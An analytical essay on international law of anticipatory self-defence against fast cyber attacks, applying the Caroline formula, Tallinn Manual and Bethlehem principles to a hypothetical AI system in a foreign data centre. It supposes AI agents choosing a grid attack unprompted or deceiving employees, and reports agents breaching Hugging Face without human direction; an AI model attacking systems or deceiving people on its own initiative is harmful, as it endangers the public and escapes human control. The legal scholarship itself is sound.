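That seems the most defensible view of the formula's status, and it means neither side can win the argument about fast attacks just by quoting Webster. A state does not automatically break the law by falling short of his exact words, and even if it meets them, it must still show that the Charter allows it to act first.

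### "Occurs" against "inherent"

The strongest case against acting first rests on the words "if an armed attack occurs" in Article 51. *Taming the Doctrine of Pre-Emption* lists Ian Brownlie, Louis Henkin and Philip Jessup among those who read them literally and would make a state wait for the attack. They also have practical reasons. It is harder to judge whether an attack is coming than to establish that one has happened. If states may act on their own judgement of a threat, they also have less reason to take it to the Security Council, whose job is to deal with threats before they turn into wars.

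Those who think states may act first rely on another word in the same sentence. Article 51 describes the right as "inherent", which implies that states already had it. Gill and Ducheine add that the drafters included the article late in the negotiations, at the request of Latin American states that wanted to protect their mutual defence treaties, and that nobody was trying to redesign self-defence. They argue that if the right covered imminent attacks in 1945, it still does, and that anyone who believes the law has changed has to prove it.

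Those who argue that the Caroline formula survived the Charter take their evidence for the law of 1945 from the trials after the Second World War. German defendants at Nuremberg argued that Germany had invaded Norway in 1940 to forestall an Allied landing. The tribunal quoted the Caroline formula as the test for such a claim and rejected the defence on the facts. The Allies had considered a landing, but the Germans did not know of those plans when they invaded, and the evidence pointed to other motives.

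The Netherlands declared war on Japan immediately after Pearl Harbor, about a month before Japan began operations against the Dutch East Indies. The Tokyo tribunal treated the declaration as defensive because the scale of Japan's offensive made it evident that Japan would attack the colony too. Gill and Ducheine consider this the better precedent because the attack was certain but still weeks away.

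The two judgments are good evidence that lawyers in the 1940s accepted some right to act first, but weaker evidence about Article 51, because both tribunals were judging events from before the Charter and neither was interpreting it. The Tokyo case also differs from an air strike because the Dutch step at issue was a declaration of war, and Japan had already attacked the Netherlands' allies across the Pacific.

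The argument that the old right survived also has a textual problem. If "inherent" preserved all of that right, it is hard to see what the words "if an armed attack occurs" add. Gill and Ducheine answer that Article 51 does not define when an attack occurs. An attack could begin when troops cross a border, or earlier, when the attacker's preparations make its intention plain. That reading is possible, but it stretches the word "occurs". The text better supports requiring a state to wait, while the history better supports allowing it to act earlier, but neither is decisive.

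### What the International Court of Justice has left open

The International Court of Justice has twice declined to decide whether a state may respond to an imminent attack. In the Nicaragua case, the parties argued only about attacks that had allegedly already happened, so the court expressed no view on the question. In *Armed Activities on the Territory of the Congo* (2005), Uganda insisted that it had not been acting against an anticipated attack, and the court again expressed no view.

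In its 2005 judgment, the court held that Article 51 permits force only within its strict confines and does not let a state use force beyond them to protect "perceived security interests". It pointed states with such concerns to the Security Council. This weighs heavily against preventive self-defence, but its implications for an attack that is about to begin are less clear, since the court had just declined to discuss that question.

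Gill and Ducheine emphasise that the Security Council, the General Assembly and international courts have never ruled out anticipatory self-defence within the limits of the Caroline formula. This is true, but the International Court of Justice has not upheld it either.

### Where governments stand

Britain has been among the clearest supporters of a right to act against imminent attacks. In April 2004 its attorney general, Lord Goldsmith, told the House of Lords that international law permits force against an imminent attack but not against a more remote threat. He traced the right to the *Caroline* and denied that Article 51 had been meant to create a new one. His statement, made a year after the invasion of Iraq, also distanced Britain from the American doctrine of 2002. In 2017 the attorneys general of Britain and Australia each cited the *Caroline* while arguing for a more flexible definition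 of imminence.

Later in 2004 the High-Level Panel on Threats, Challenges and Change, which advised UN Secretary-General Kofi Annan, reached much the same conclusion as Goldsmith. It said a threatened state could act if the attack was imminent, nothing else would deflect it and the response was proportionate. If the threat was not imminent, the state should take its evidence to the Security Council. Annan agreed in 2005 that Article 51 covers imminent threats. According to Gill and Ducheine, the Institut de Droit International, an association of international lawyers, also supports a right to act within the limits of the Caroline formula.

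Governments did not adopt the panel's position. The Non-Aligned Movement replied in 2005 that Article 51 is restrictive and should not be rewritten or reinterpreted. The African Union's common position that year called for scrupulous compliance with the article. At the World Summit that September, states declared the Charter sufficient to deal with the full range of threats and left out the panel's sentence on imminent attacks. Supporters and opponents of anticipatory self-defence could both accept that wording, since each side believes the Charter already supports its view.

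The African Union's 2024 common position on cyberspace, which O'Meara cites, accepts that cyber operations can trigger the right of self-defence. That alone does not settle how early a state may exercise that right.

Statements by large groups can also hide differences among their members. Uganda and Sierra Leone both belong to the Non-Aligned Movement, yet both invoked the *Caroline* or its formula in 1981, when Israel bombed an Iraqi nuclear reactor. Uganda did so to condemn the attack, and a government may cite a test only to say that another state failed it, without accepting that any state could pass. Still, some states that condemned the bombing objected that the threat was not imminent, while others objected to any force against a mere threat.

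O'Meara calls the law on imminent attacks unsettled, and that is hard to dispute. A state that struck first, even on excellent evidence, could expect many governments to call the strike unlawful on principle.

### The formula and the five-minute attack

Suppose the AI system in State B will attack State A's grid at noon, and State A needs six hours to prepare and carry out a strike that would land before the attack begins. At six in the morning, A still has plenty of time to deliberate and to try alternatives to force. At a minute to noon, it has no time for either, but a strike would still take six hours. Read literally, the Caroline formula therefore allows A to use force only when it is too late to prevent the attack.

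Webster's commander on the Niagara did not have this problem. The rebels' campaign had gone on for two weeks and would have continued the next day, so the British could have waited a few hours and still had a chance to stop it. A would not have the problem either if it had a cyber operation ready that could disable the system in one minute, because A could wait until the attack began and still stop most of it.

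Even with an air strike, A can put off its final decision for most of the morning. Preparing the aircraft is not a use of force, although A would have to make sure the preparations did not amount to an unlawful threat. If preparation takes five and a half of the six hours and the flight takes the last half-hour, A can start preparing at six, keep looking for alternatives, and decide at half past eleven, but it must still commit half an hour before the system does anything. A would also need to know that the attack is due at noon, and in the data-centre case it knows only that the system may attack.

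Webster's other demands fit a data centre well. Waiting for daylight becomes waiting, if A can, until the night shift has left the building. Separating the innocent from the guilty means asking what else runs on those machines, perhaps a hospital's records. Seizing the boat corresponds roughly to cutting the power line instead of destroying the site. Only Webster's timing requirement stops making sense when the attack is fast.

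A strict reader of Article 51 can accept this result. On the view of Brownlie, Henkin and Jessup, A never had a right to strike before the attack. It must protect its grid, press B to act and go to the Security Council. If the system does attack, A may use force only to stop whatever is still coming. The position is coherent, and its supporters would say it leads to fewer wars than any alternative. But a state whose defences fail may have to absorb a five-minute attack with weeks of consequences.

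Accepting a right to act first while reading the formula literally is harder to defend, because A would then have a right it could never use against this kind of attack. Most supporters of the right therefore read Webster less strictly. Gill and Ducheine take the formula to allow action in the last feasible "window of opportunity", once the attacker's intention and capability are clear. Waxman and Forcese think it need not be a bright-line rule. Green finds that states have become more flexible about timing, especially since 2001, but still require some link in time between the threat and the response.

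Thomas Oakley, a retired American military lawyer, goes much further in the Lieber Institute's *Through the Looking Glass, Again* (2026), arguing that imminence is the wrong test and that the *Caroline* standard is about necessity. He would allow a state to use force if an adversary has threatened or committed an armed attack or something tantamount to one, if alternatives have failed or are impracticable, and if competent intelligence shows that force is "presently required to protect national security interests". Oakley notes that at least one state recently defended a military campaign on the ground that its window for action was closing.

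Oakley is right that Webster wrote about necessity and did not use the word "imminent". But Webster required a necessity of self-defence, and "national security interests" is far broader and appears nowhere in the formula. It is also close to the "perceived security interests" that the International Court of Justice ruled out as a justification for force in 2005. Oakley accepts that this reasoning can justify preventive self-defence, which nearly all states reject. A could use it to bomb the data centre months before anyone had decided to attack the grid, if it expected the site to be too well defended later. Gill and Ducheine's reading would not allow that, because A could not point to anyone's clear intention to attack.

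## The last window of opportunity

Under the last-window reading, an attack is imminent once the attacker is clearly committed to it and the defender must act now or lose its chance to defend itself. An attack three weeks away can therefore be imminent if today is the last day on which the victim could stop it. An attack due tomorrow morning may not be imminent yet if the victim could still stop it tonight. This reading lets State A strike before a five-minute attack begins, which a literal reading of Webster does not. How far ahead State A may strike depends mostly on what "clearly committed" means.

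### From Schmitt's three conditions to Rule 73

Michael Schmitt, the American lawyer who later edited the Tallinn Manual, set out an early version of the test in *Computer Network Attack and the Use of Force in International Law* (1999). The paper dealt with a narrower problem than the data-centre case. Suppose a state hacks into its neighbour's air defences and switches them off. That may not amount to an armed attack, but it may well mean that bombers are on their way. Schmitt argued that the neighbour could respond with force before the bombers arrived if three things were true:

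- the computer attack was part of an overall operation culminating in an armed attack;
- it was an "irrevocable step" in an attack that was imminent, in the sense of near-term, and probably unavoidable;
- the defender was acting in advance, during the last possible window in which it could effectively counter the attack.

This strict test applied only after the attacker had taken an irreversible hostile step, and the armed attack still had to be close in time. Schmitt later put less weight on how close the attack was. In a 2011 article quoted in Hayward's *Evaluating the “Imminence” of a Cyber Attack for Purposes of Anticipatory Self-Defense* (2017), he argued that lawyers should measure imminence by when the defender must act rather than by when the attack will occur.

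The experts behind the first Tallinn Manual took up the idea in 2013. Their rule had the number 15 in that edition and became Rule 73 in the edition of 2017. Under it, a state may defend itself with force once a cyber armed attack has begun or is imminent. In the commentary, a majority rejected the view that an attack is imminent only when the attacker is about to launch it. They preferred a "last feasible window of opportunity", which has two conditions:

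- Commitment: the attacker is "clearly committed to launching an armed attack".
- Last chance: the victim "will lose its opportunity to effectively defend itself unless it acts".

The attacker must be clearly committed to an attack at the same time as the victim has its last window of opportunity to defend itself effectively. That window may open just before the attack or, in some cases, long before it. This test drops Schmitt's requirements of an irrevocable step and a near-term attack, and "clearly committed" is looser than either. For example, a government can be clearly committed in March to an attack in June and still call it off in May.

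In the experts' example, a state has incontrovertible information that an enemy is preparing a cyber attack that will blow up its main oil pipeline within two weeks by raising the pressure until the pipe bursts. The state cannot protect the pipeline's controllers because it does not know which flaw the enemy will exploit, but it knows when and where the people running the operation will meet. The experts would let it strike the meeting if lesser means were inadequate, even though the explosions might be two weeks away.

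State A, in the data-centre case, is in a weaker position than the state with the pipeline. That state knows that its enemy has decided to attack, and its window closes when the people at the meeting go home. State A knows only that a system may attack, and the data centre will still be there next week.

According to its introduction, *Tallinn Manual 2.0* expresses only the opinions of two groups of experts, and the rules carried over from the first edition still represent the views of the first group. A third edition is in preparation. According to the Estonian Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Tallinn Workshops on International Law and Cyber Operations* (2023), the plan as of February 2022 was to keep a similar structure, consult governments in 2024 and 2025, finish the manuscript in 2026, and publish in 2027. The subjects that had prompted significant discussion were sovereignty, intervention,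 due diligence and collective countermeasures, and imminence was not among them. On that timetable, the 2017 version of Rule 73 is still the latest. The plan does not indicate that the rule will change, though governments' comments could lead to a revision.

### Governments for and against

Australia has adopted the test almost word for word. In a 2017 speech, its attorney general, George Brandis, said that a state may act when the attacker is clearly committed and the victim will otherwise lose its "last opportunity to effectively defend itself". Australia repeated the passage in a 2021 statement to the United Nations on cyber operations. Brandis gave the example of a cyber attack that could kill many people and that an enemy might launch in a split second, and asked whether anyone would seriously deny the victim a right to act before then. The example is a good argument against making a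 state wait for the launch, but it doesn't help decide whether the state may act an hour or a year earlier.

*The Virginia-Georgetown Manual Concerning the Use of Force Under International Law* (Graham, 2024), a restatement of the law by a group of experts, cites two other official documents in support of the last-window reading: a 2011 US Justice Department paper on killing an American who was a senior al-Qaeda leader, and a British parliamentary committee's report on drone strikes. Both concern terrorism, and a parliamentary committee does not speak for the government.

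Other governments are stricter. Germany holds that strikes against a prospective attacker "who has not yet initiated an attack" are not lawful self-defence, so A could not act against the data centre until the system had launched its attack. France would respond to a cyber attack that has not yet been triggered, but only if the attack is certain, about to happen and serious enough. A might therefore have to wait until a few minutes before the attack, which would be too late for a state that needs six hours.

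Graham concludes that even states that accept anticipatory self-defence have not agreed on the last window test. O'Meara finds limited support for the test and notes that most states have taken no clear position on anticipatory self-defence. He also warns that the test invites abuse, especially if a state can claim that its last window opened long before the attack and the attack's timing is not a separate limit. A government relying on this reading would have the support of the Tallinn experts and a few allies, but could expect many other governments to object.

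### Planted malware and the line between preparing and deciding

Under the Manual, a state may use force in anticipation of a cyber attack only if it has good grounds for thinking that its enemy has made "an actual decision to attack". Open hostility and the ability to launch devastating cyber attacks are not enough. Until it has those grounds, the state must rely on measures short of force and on the Security Council.

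Malicious code hidden in a victim's systems makes this distinction hard to draw, because the attacker may have planted it without yet deciding to use it. The Tallinn experts treated two kinds of code differently. The first, a logic bomb, goes off by itself when some condition occurs, such as a date or the start-up of a particular machine, so the attacker has no further decision to make after planting it. The experts considered planting one to be an imminent armed attack if the triggering condition is likely to occur, and compared it to laying mines in a shipping lane.

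Remotely activated malware needs a signal from its owner, who must still decide whether to send it. The experts held that an attack is not imminent if the owner has merely acquired the ability to launch one in future. It becomes imminent if the owner has decided to use the malware and the victim must act or lose its chance to defend itself.

The experts admitted that the distinction will often be difficult to draw in practice. O'Meara agrees, and thinks it is hardest when a cyber attack would come on its own, because there are no troop movements to show what the planted code is for. Governments are also far from treating dormant code as a reason for war. At the February 2022 workshop in Tallinn, a participant pointed out that it is unclear whether installing malware without activating it even violates the victim's sovereignty, a far less serious wrong than an armed attack.

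Applying the logic-bomb rule to the data-centre case raises a practical problem, because commitment is easiest to show for the kind of malware that an air strike is least able to stop. If the code is already inside A's grid and will go off by itself, destroying the data centre it came from does not defuse it. A has to find the code and remove it, and if it can do that in time, force is unnecessary. Bombing makes more sense against remotely activated malware, because it could destroy the machine that would send the signal, provided there is only one such machine.

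### Working out the last useful moment

Some simple arithmetic shows how the last-chance condition depends on speed. It is only an illustration, and no court or government has adopted it. Suppose an attacker launches at time T and the harm follows after an interval E. The defender needs a period R to prepare and carry out its response, which has to take effect before the harm does. The last useful moment for the defender to start is then

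T + E − R.

| Attack and response | Launch to harm (E) | Time to respond (R) | Last useful moment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow attack, air strike | 48 hours | 6 hours | 42 hours after launch |
| Five-minute attack, air strike | 5 minutes | 6 hours | 5 hours 55 minutes before launch |
| Five-minute attack, aircraft ready and half an hour away | 5 minutes | 30 minutes | 25 minutes before launch |
| Five-minute attack, cyber operation ready to run | 5 minutes | 1 minute | 4 minutes after launch |

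When E is longer than R, the defender can wait until after the launch. Graham calls a response at that stage "interceptive" self-defence and gives the example of a missile still in flight. The state can argue that the armed attack has already begun, so it does not need the disputed right to act first. It needs that right only when R is longer than E, and then only for the difference between them.

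The formula makes the simplifying assumption that all the harm arrives at once. A real attack might black out one city after another during the five minutes, and a response four minutes in would save only the last of them.

R also depends on the defender's own choices, such as whether it keeps aircraft ready. If A wants to give B's government two hours to cut the power before A strikes, it has to call two hours earlier. Awkwardly, the formula also lets a slow defender use force earlier than a fast one facing the same threat. A state that neglected its network defences and bought only bombers would have the right to strike earliest. The condition of necessity only partly corrects this. Other governments could ask why A had no gentler option, but if it really had none, force would still be necessary.

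The greater difficulty is that A may not know T. If the system can launch at any time, A can truthfully say on any day that it may lose its chance unless it acts at once. The last-chance condition therefore always holds, and only the commitment condition restrains A. In any case, a strike ordered now would work only if the system did nothing for the next five hours and fifty-five minutes.

### Hayward's two views and three hypotheticals

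Ryan Hayward's 2017 note, written when he was a law student at Columbia, is among the few attempts to apply imminence to the way people build cyber weapons. He begins with two views of imminence. On the "about to be launched" view, a defender may act only just before the attack, which for a cyber attack presumably means the moment before someone presses the key. Hayward thinks this makes anticipatory self-defence useless against finished code, because the harm follows the keystroke almost at once. He compares it to waiting for someone holding a bomb to press the trigger. He therefore prefers the second view, the "last possible window".

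Hayward also discusses "elongated imminence", a term Harold Koh coined as the State Department's legal adviser under President Obama. On Koh's theory, a government that finds terrorists designing suicide vests need not wait for them to board a plane before it acts. Hayward argues that this is the same idea as the last window of opportunity, because designing a vest is strong evidence of an intention to attack, and by the time the bomber reaches the airport it is probably too late to stop the attack.

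To decide whether the window is closing, Hayward would have a government estimate how likely it is that the enemy will attack, how likely it is that the harm will amount to an armed attack, and how likely it is that this is the last moment for an effective response. He tries the two views on three cases:

- The planted code. An adversary has penetrated much of the American electric grid and has finished the code to shut it down. It could do so at any moment, but there is no concrete reason to believe that it intends to in the near future. The United States may not act on the "about to be launched" view. On the last-window view, Hayward finds it "clearly entitled to take action".
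- The declared intention. An adversary has announced that it will shut down the grid, but the United States has strong reason to believe that it has written no software and penetrated no networks. Force is unlawful on the "about to be launched" view and probably unlawful on the last-window view as well, since there is still time for diplomacy and for better defences.
- The USB stick. The code is ready, but an agent must plug it into a particular machine inside an American facility, and the United States is confident that the agent has not got in. Force is probably unlawful on the "about to be launched" view. Hayward calls it a close call on the last-window view, because the United States could still catch the agent but would be taking a large risk.

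The answer about the declared intention seems right, and it fits the Manual. The adversary may well be committed to attacking, but the United States has not reached its last chance to defend itself. The USB case is less of a close call than Hayward suggests, because the agent has to enter an American building. The United States can post guards, search the agent at the door and block the machine's USB ports, and force abroad is necessary only if these measures would not be enough.

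Hayward's answer about the planted code does not fit the Manual. Hayward reasons that the window is about to close because the adversary could attack at any moment and nobody could stop the attack once it began. That establishes the Manual's last-chance condition but leaves out commitment, although Hayward quotes both conditions in a footnote. The Tallinn experts considered almost the same facts when they discussed remotely activated malware, and they concluded that acquiring the capability to attack in future does not make an attack imminent. The case also fails Schmitt's 1999 test, since nothing suggests that an attack is near or probably unavoidable. Hayward's answer is also hard to reconcile with Hayward's own list of estimates, which begins with the likelihood that the enemy will attack.

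In Hayward's defence, one could argue that the code is evidence of a decision. A spy who wants to read the grid operator's email doesn't need a program that turns off the lights, and no state writes one without some thought of using it. But the same is true of most weapons, and a state might plant such code as a reserve for a war it hopes to avoid, or to deter its rival from starting one. If planted code were enough to justify a first strike, two rivals that had each planted it in the other's grid would both have a right to strike first and a good reason to do so quickly.

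In this example, the United States has also found the code, so it can start removing the code instead of using force. Hayward's conclusion would be more plausible if he added that the code was impossible to remove and that the adversary had ordered an attack. With those additions, the example would also satisfy the Manual.

### Why grave cyber attacks took years to build

In the rest of his note, Hayward argues for caution. He says that a cyber attack grave enough to count as an armed attack takes a long time to prepare, which gives the victim a chance to detect it and usually makes it less imminent than a nervous government would suppose. In his view, writers who assumed that no state could see a cyber attack coming were looking only at the launch. He gives four technical reasons for his position.

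Such cyber weapons are made for one target. Unlike bombs, which damage whatever they land on, they need a particular flaw, access to it, and code written to exploit it. Stuxnet searched for one Siemens program for industrial control systems and was designed for an installation of 984 linked machines. Its developers also had to know how much stress would break a centrifuge's rotor. Hayward cites an estimate that writing it would have taken ten people two or three years. Floods of traffic like the one that hit Estonia in 2007 are easy to reuse against other targets, but they almost never amount to armed attacks.

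Many of these weapons also work only once. After Stuxnet came to light, security experts analysed it and its targets could repair the flaws it had used. An attacker that knows it can use a weapon only once has a reason to hold back. But the attacker also has a reason to hurry if it suspects that the victim is about to find the code, which Hayward does not mention.

Some targets have no connection to the internet, so the attacker must get someone inside. Stuxnet reached the Natanz plant on a USB drive. The United States reportedly tried something similar against North Korea's nuclear programme and failed because it could not reach the core machines.

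Finally, new software has errors. An attacker needs time to test a complicated weapon, and it may still fail. Hayward compares this to the launch of the American government's health insurance website, which did not work, and Apple's first Maps application, which directed drivers across an airport runway. Stuxnet contained bugs even though its makers had spent years on it.

These reasons support the claim about time better than the claim about detection. Hayward's evidence that governments will see attacks coming consists largely of American plans and budgets, such as a programme to place sensors in power companies' networks and a large increase in the Pentagon's cyber teams. He concedes that more resources do not necessarily solve a problem. But in his own examples, Iran did not catch Stuxnet while its makers were developing it, and North Korean hackers spent more than two months inside Sony's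 systems, mapping them, before they did any damage. O'Meara cites the observation that victims often notice the effects of malware but not its planting.

Hayward also treats an attack as less imminent if it is less likely to succeed, which confuses likelihood with timing. An attack is no further off because the weapon has only a one-in-three chance of working. The Bethlehem principles are clearer because they list the probability of an attack separately from its immediacy.

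### Whether AI has overtaken these reasons

Hayward was writing about weapons that scarce human experts built by hand. The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 shows how much of that work AI agents can now do. OpenAI's agents got into the company's systems in about two days with no human directing them. A human team might spend longer than that on planning.

This weakens Hayward's argument about labour more than anything else in the note. If agents can find and exploit flaws within days, the supply of expert programmers no longer limits how quickly attacks can be developed. The point about single use is also weaker, since an attacker that can easily find another flaw loses little by using one. Defenders can use the same systems to find and repair flaws first, but the operator of an old power station may need months to install a repair.

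The arguments about access and testing have held up better. The agents at Hugging Face attacked a company they could reach over the internet, without having to carry anything into a locked building, and they did not destroy any machinery. To burn out a transformer, an attacker has to know how that transformer and its safety devices behave, and writing code faster does not give the attacker one to practise on. An AI system could still get some of this knowledge from stolen manuals and simulations, and could trick an employee into plugging in an infected USB stick, much as Stuxnet's makers relied on unwitting workers. A government should no longer assume that it has years, but the agents' speed against a website does not prove that a grid would fall in two days.

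The bigger change is that states may get less warning of an attack. Hayward expected software developers stockpiling code to be the new "troops massing menacingly at the border", a phrase he borrows from another writer. With capable agents, an attacker does not need to hire developers, and there may be no stockpile until shortly before the attack. A data centre that writes accounting software in the morning could write an attack in the afternoon, and it would look much the same from outside. Many countries would then have the capability all the time. If capability were enough to justify anticipatory self-defence, as in Hayward's answer about the planted code, states could always argue for bombing each other's largest data centres. The commitment condition therefore becomes more important as such systems spread.

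### What "clearly committed" could mean for an AI system

The Tallinn experts had people in mind when they wrote about an actual decision to attack. In the simplest AI case, people still make the decision. If B's military orders a system to shut down A's grid at noon on Friday, B commits itself to the attack by giving the order, even though software will carry it out.

Suppose instead that B orders the system to shut down the grid as soon as it finds a way in. No human has to decide anything further, so the system resembles a logic bomb triggered by finding a flaw. By the experts' reasoning, B is committed once it switches the system on, and the remaining question is whether the system is likely to find a flaw. This is probably the strongest case for a lawful early strike on AI infrastructure, because B may be committed for days or weeks before the attack.

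A vaguer instruction presents a harder case. B might tell the system to keep A's navy in port, and the system might identify a blackout as a way to do so. B's officers would be committed to the aim but might never have considered an attack on the grid. On Haataja's view, B would be responsible for the use of force if the attack occurred, even if nobody had foreseen it. But that responsibility would not show that B had been committed to the attack beforehand. A would need evidence that the system was moving towards an attack on the grid, and that B's officers either knew this or had left the system free to choose any means.

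If nobody gave a relevant order, A has only the system's own behaviour to go on. A written plan of attack may not show commitment, because an AI agent may write a dozen plans and drop eleven of them within a minute, and copies of the same agent may pursue different ones. A better test, borrowing from Schmitt's irrevocable step, might treat a system as clearly committed once it has begun to do things that make sense only as part of the attack and no person has to approve what remains. This test relies on conduct, as Graham does when he distinguishes an imminent attack from a mere combination of presumed intent and means. A would need evidence of such conduct, which it may not be able to observe from outside. It also remains doubtful whether an attack that no person intended is an armed attack at all, and the test would help A only if A could first overcome that objection.

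Even a good definition may be of no use if the attacker commits too late. The last-window reading permits a strike only if the attacker is already committed at the last useful moment, so the commitment must exist at least R − E before the launch. In the data-centre case that is five hours and fifty-five minutes. Human planners usually meet this requirement because they take days to organise an attack after deciding on it. An AI system might settle on an attack one minute before launching it. A's last useful moment would then have passed nearly six hours earlier, when there was no commitment. The two conditions would never hold together, and A would be no better off than under a literal reading of Webster.

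A could look for an earlier human decision to serve as the clear commitment. An open-ended order to attack would be enough. B's refusal to switch the system off after A had shown B what the system was about to do might also be enough, because that refusal is a government's choice and A might learn of it hours before the attack. Without such a decision, A might ask other states to accept the likelihood of an attack in place of a clear commitment. Hayward's estimates of likelihood point towards this approach, but a strike on a system that is not yet committed to an attack is hard to distinguish from preventive self-defence.

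A's remaining option is to reduce R. If A can isolate its grid within five minutes of the first sign of trouble, or has arranged with B for an engineer to cut the data centre's power that quickly, it does not need anyone to be committed in advance and probably does not need to use force either.

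## The Bethlehem principles and imminence judged by several factors

Under the eighth Bethlehem principle, a state judges whether an attack is imminent by weighing several factors together, and timing is only one of them. A government that cannot show that the attacker is clearly committed may still be able to show that an attack is likely, would do terrible damage, and would be hard to stop later. Under the last-window reading, this argument fails unless the attacker is also committed.

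### Principles written for terrorism

In 2012 Daniel Bethlehem, a former legal adviser to Britain's Foreign and Commonwealth Office, published sixteen principles in the *American Journal of International Law* on when a state may use force against non-state actors that attack it, or are about to attack it, from another country. Deeks (2013), in *Readings*, writes that Bethlehem was addressing a gap between academic writing on self-defence and what governments were doing and needed to know after a decade of fighting al-Qaeda and similar groups abroad. None of those governments had set out its position on all the disputed points in one public document.

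Bethlehem published the principles in a personal capacity, but he claimed some authority for them because they drew on several years of discussion with lawyers from the foreign ministries, defence ministries and armed forces of states with experience of such operations. He argued that these discussions carry particular weight where they inform what states do and so help shape customary law. He accepted that the principles were controversial.

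His argument about weight has an obvious weakness, since the lawyers came from states already using force abroad, and other governments cannot object to a legal view they have not heard. Deeks makes the more modest case that the principles are a useful checklist even for states that disagree with the entries.

### The five factors

Principle 8 tells a state to consider all relevant circumstances when it judges whether an armed attack is imminent. It names five, which Bethlehem meant as indications and not as a complete list:

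1. **The nature and immediacy of the threat.** This covers what kind of attack the state expects and how soon.
2. **The probability of an attack.**
3. **Any pattern of attacks.** The state considers whether the attack would belong to "a concerted pattern of continuing armed activity". As O’Meara explains, earlier attacks are evidence that the attacker is able and willing to strike again, so a state that has suffered them has less left to prove.
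4. **The likely scale of the attack,** including the injury, loss or damage it would cause if nobody did anything to reduce it.
5. **Other opportunities.** The state considers how likely it is to get another chance to act effectively with less harm to bystanders. If a bomb-maker will be driving alone on an empty road tomorrow, that is a reason not to hit his family home today.

The fourth factor is ambiguous. O'Meara points out that it might set a different threshold of violence for attacks that have not happened yet, or only repeat the general rule that only sufficiently grave attacks count as armed attacks. If it only repeats the rule, the defender has no extra freedom to act early against a more destructive attack. But a government could read the factor as permission to act sooner, or on weaker evidence, when more lives are at stake.

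Lawyers had proposed similar lists before. The Chatham House Principles, which a group of British-based experts drew up in 2005, included among their factors the attacker's capability, the defender's geographical situation and the record of past attacks.

Under the last sentence of Principle 8, a state may conclude that an attack is imminent without specific evidence of where it will take place or of its precise nature, provided that there is "a reasonable and objective basis" for the conclusion. This applies to a government that knows a cell has explosives and means to use them this week, but does not know which railway station it has chosen. The sentence does not mention a state that has no idea when the attack will come.

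Two footnotes make the principles stricter. Under the first, a "reasonable and objective basis" means that credible information, and all the information reasonably available, must support the conclusion with "a high degree of confidence". The second requires an intention to complete the attack. This requirement brings the principles closer to the Tallinn Manual's condition of clear commitment, although a person can intend to finish something long before becoming committed to it. It also makes State A's case harder if nobody directs the system in the data centre, because A would then have to argue that software can have an intention in the legal sense.

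### The host state's consent

A strike on a data centre hits State B's territory even if a private company runs the system. Principle 10 therefore requires A to have B's consent in most cases. Principle 11 removes this requirement if B is colluding with the attackers or otherwise unwilling to restrain them, and Principle 12 removes it if B is unable to restrain them. Lawyers call these exceptions the unwilling-or-unable doctrine.

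Governments made this argument long before Bethlehem wrote it down. Terranova, in *Protecting State Sovereignty in the Age of Emerging Technologies*, finds it, stated or implied, in South Africa's defence of its action against guerrillas in Zambia in 1980, Israel's defence of its attacks on the Palestine Liberation Organization in Lebanon in 1981, and the American raid that killed Osama bin Laden in Pakistan in 2011. Turkey put it most plainly in 1996, when it told the Security Council that it could not be expected to stand idle until Iraq regained control of its north, where a group attacking Turkey had its bases.

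Terranova cites writers who would judge whether a host state is unable to deal with an armed group by factors such as its resources, its response to earlier attacks, and whether it took proper care to stop armed groups from using its territory.

The doctrine remains heavily contested. A majority of the Tallinn experts accepted it if force is necessary and is the only effective defence. Britain also accepts it, as Just Security's *The United Kingdom's "Modern Law of Self-Defence"—Part III* notes with some reservations. *Self-Defence against Non-State Actors* (2019) describes academics as divided over both the doctrine and Bethlehem's principles, and mentions a "Plea against the Abusive Invocation of Self-Defence" that academics could sign.

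France has rejected the doctrine for cyber operations. The French Ministry of Defence prepared the country's position, dated 9 September 2019 (CCDCOE, *National position of France (2019)*, 2019). France requires the attack to be attributable to a state, directly or indirectly, and expressly disagrees with the Tallinn majority (Opinio Juris, *France's Declaration on International Law in Cyberspace*, 2019). On this view, A could not bomb a private company's data centre even if B refused to act, unless B's conduct made the attack attributable to B.

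Terranova accepts that states may defend themselves against non-state actors abroad but would narrow the doctrine for AI. She expects armed groups to use AI as a weapon and defences to lag behind, especially in the least developed countries. Many of those countries would then be "unable" to stop attacks from their soil, and stronger states could use force there without their consent. Her main proposal is to drop the word "unable", so that consent would be required unless the host state was unwilling to stop the attacks. She also recommends more regulation of AI and more investment in defences against it.

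It does seem unfair to bomb a country whose government is trying its best. But A's hospitals lose power whether or not B is to blame, and regulation and investment would come too late to protect A from this attack.

Inability may also be rarer for data centres than Terranova expects. A large data centre has an address and a grid connection, so B could cut the power without understanding the AI system inside. B is more likely to be unable to stop the system if it has spread across rented servers in a dozen buildings.

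Speed is the harder problem, because hardly any government could find and stop a five-minute attack while it was happening. If "unable" meant "not fast enough", the exception would apply to almost every such attack. It would be better to judge B's ability by what it could do in the time A has. If A has six hours to prepare a strike, for example, it usually has time to contact B.

A call could still backfire if someone in B's government warned the company. Akande and Liefländer (2013), in *Clarifying Necessity, Imminence, and Proportionality in the Law of Self-Defense*, recognise this problem in terrorism cases. They note that the defender cannot ask the host state for help if that state is itself involved, and that even exploring the possibility may be unrealistic if the information could leak. If the host is merely unable to act, the defender can generally explore more alternatives, such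 as a joint operation. A's case for striking alone should therefore be harder to prove if B is incapable than if B is hostile.

### Three governments adopt the list

The United States was the first to endorse Principle 8 publicly. Brian Egan (2016), then the State Department's legal adviser, adopted its approach to imminence, including the principle's closing sentence, in his 1 April 2016 speech *International Law, Legal Diplomacy, and the Counter-ISIL Campaign*.

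Britain followed on 11 January 2017, when its attorney general, Jeremy Wright, said in *Attorney General’s speech at the International Institute for Strategic Studies* that the government "follows and endorses" the five factors in considering whether an attack by a non-state actor is imminent. Three months later his Australian counterpart, George Brandis (2017), also adopted them in *The Right of Self-Defence Against Imminent Armed Attack in International Law*.

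Wright turned the factors into questions for ministers: how certain the attack is, how soon it could come, how large it is likely to be, whether this could be the last clear opportunity to act, and whether Britain could credibly do anything else to prevent it. The last question is about necessity in general and is not among Bethlehem's five factors. These examples omit Bethlehem's concern for a later opportunity that would harm fewer bystanders. They also omit the pattern of past attacks, although Wright relied on a "proven track record" elsewhere in the speech.

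Wright also went further than Bethlehem by allowing a state to act without knowing when an attack will come. Principle 8 covers only uncertainty about where an attack will take place and exactly what it will be. Wright said that Britain would not always know "where and when", and that a state need not wait until it had established the target and timing, because terrorists are often opportunists with no fixed plans. O'Meara finds the addition troubling, because a state that does not know when an attack will come has no obvious way to tell when its last chance to stop it will pass.

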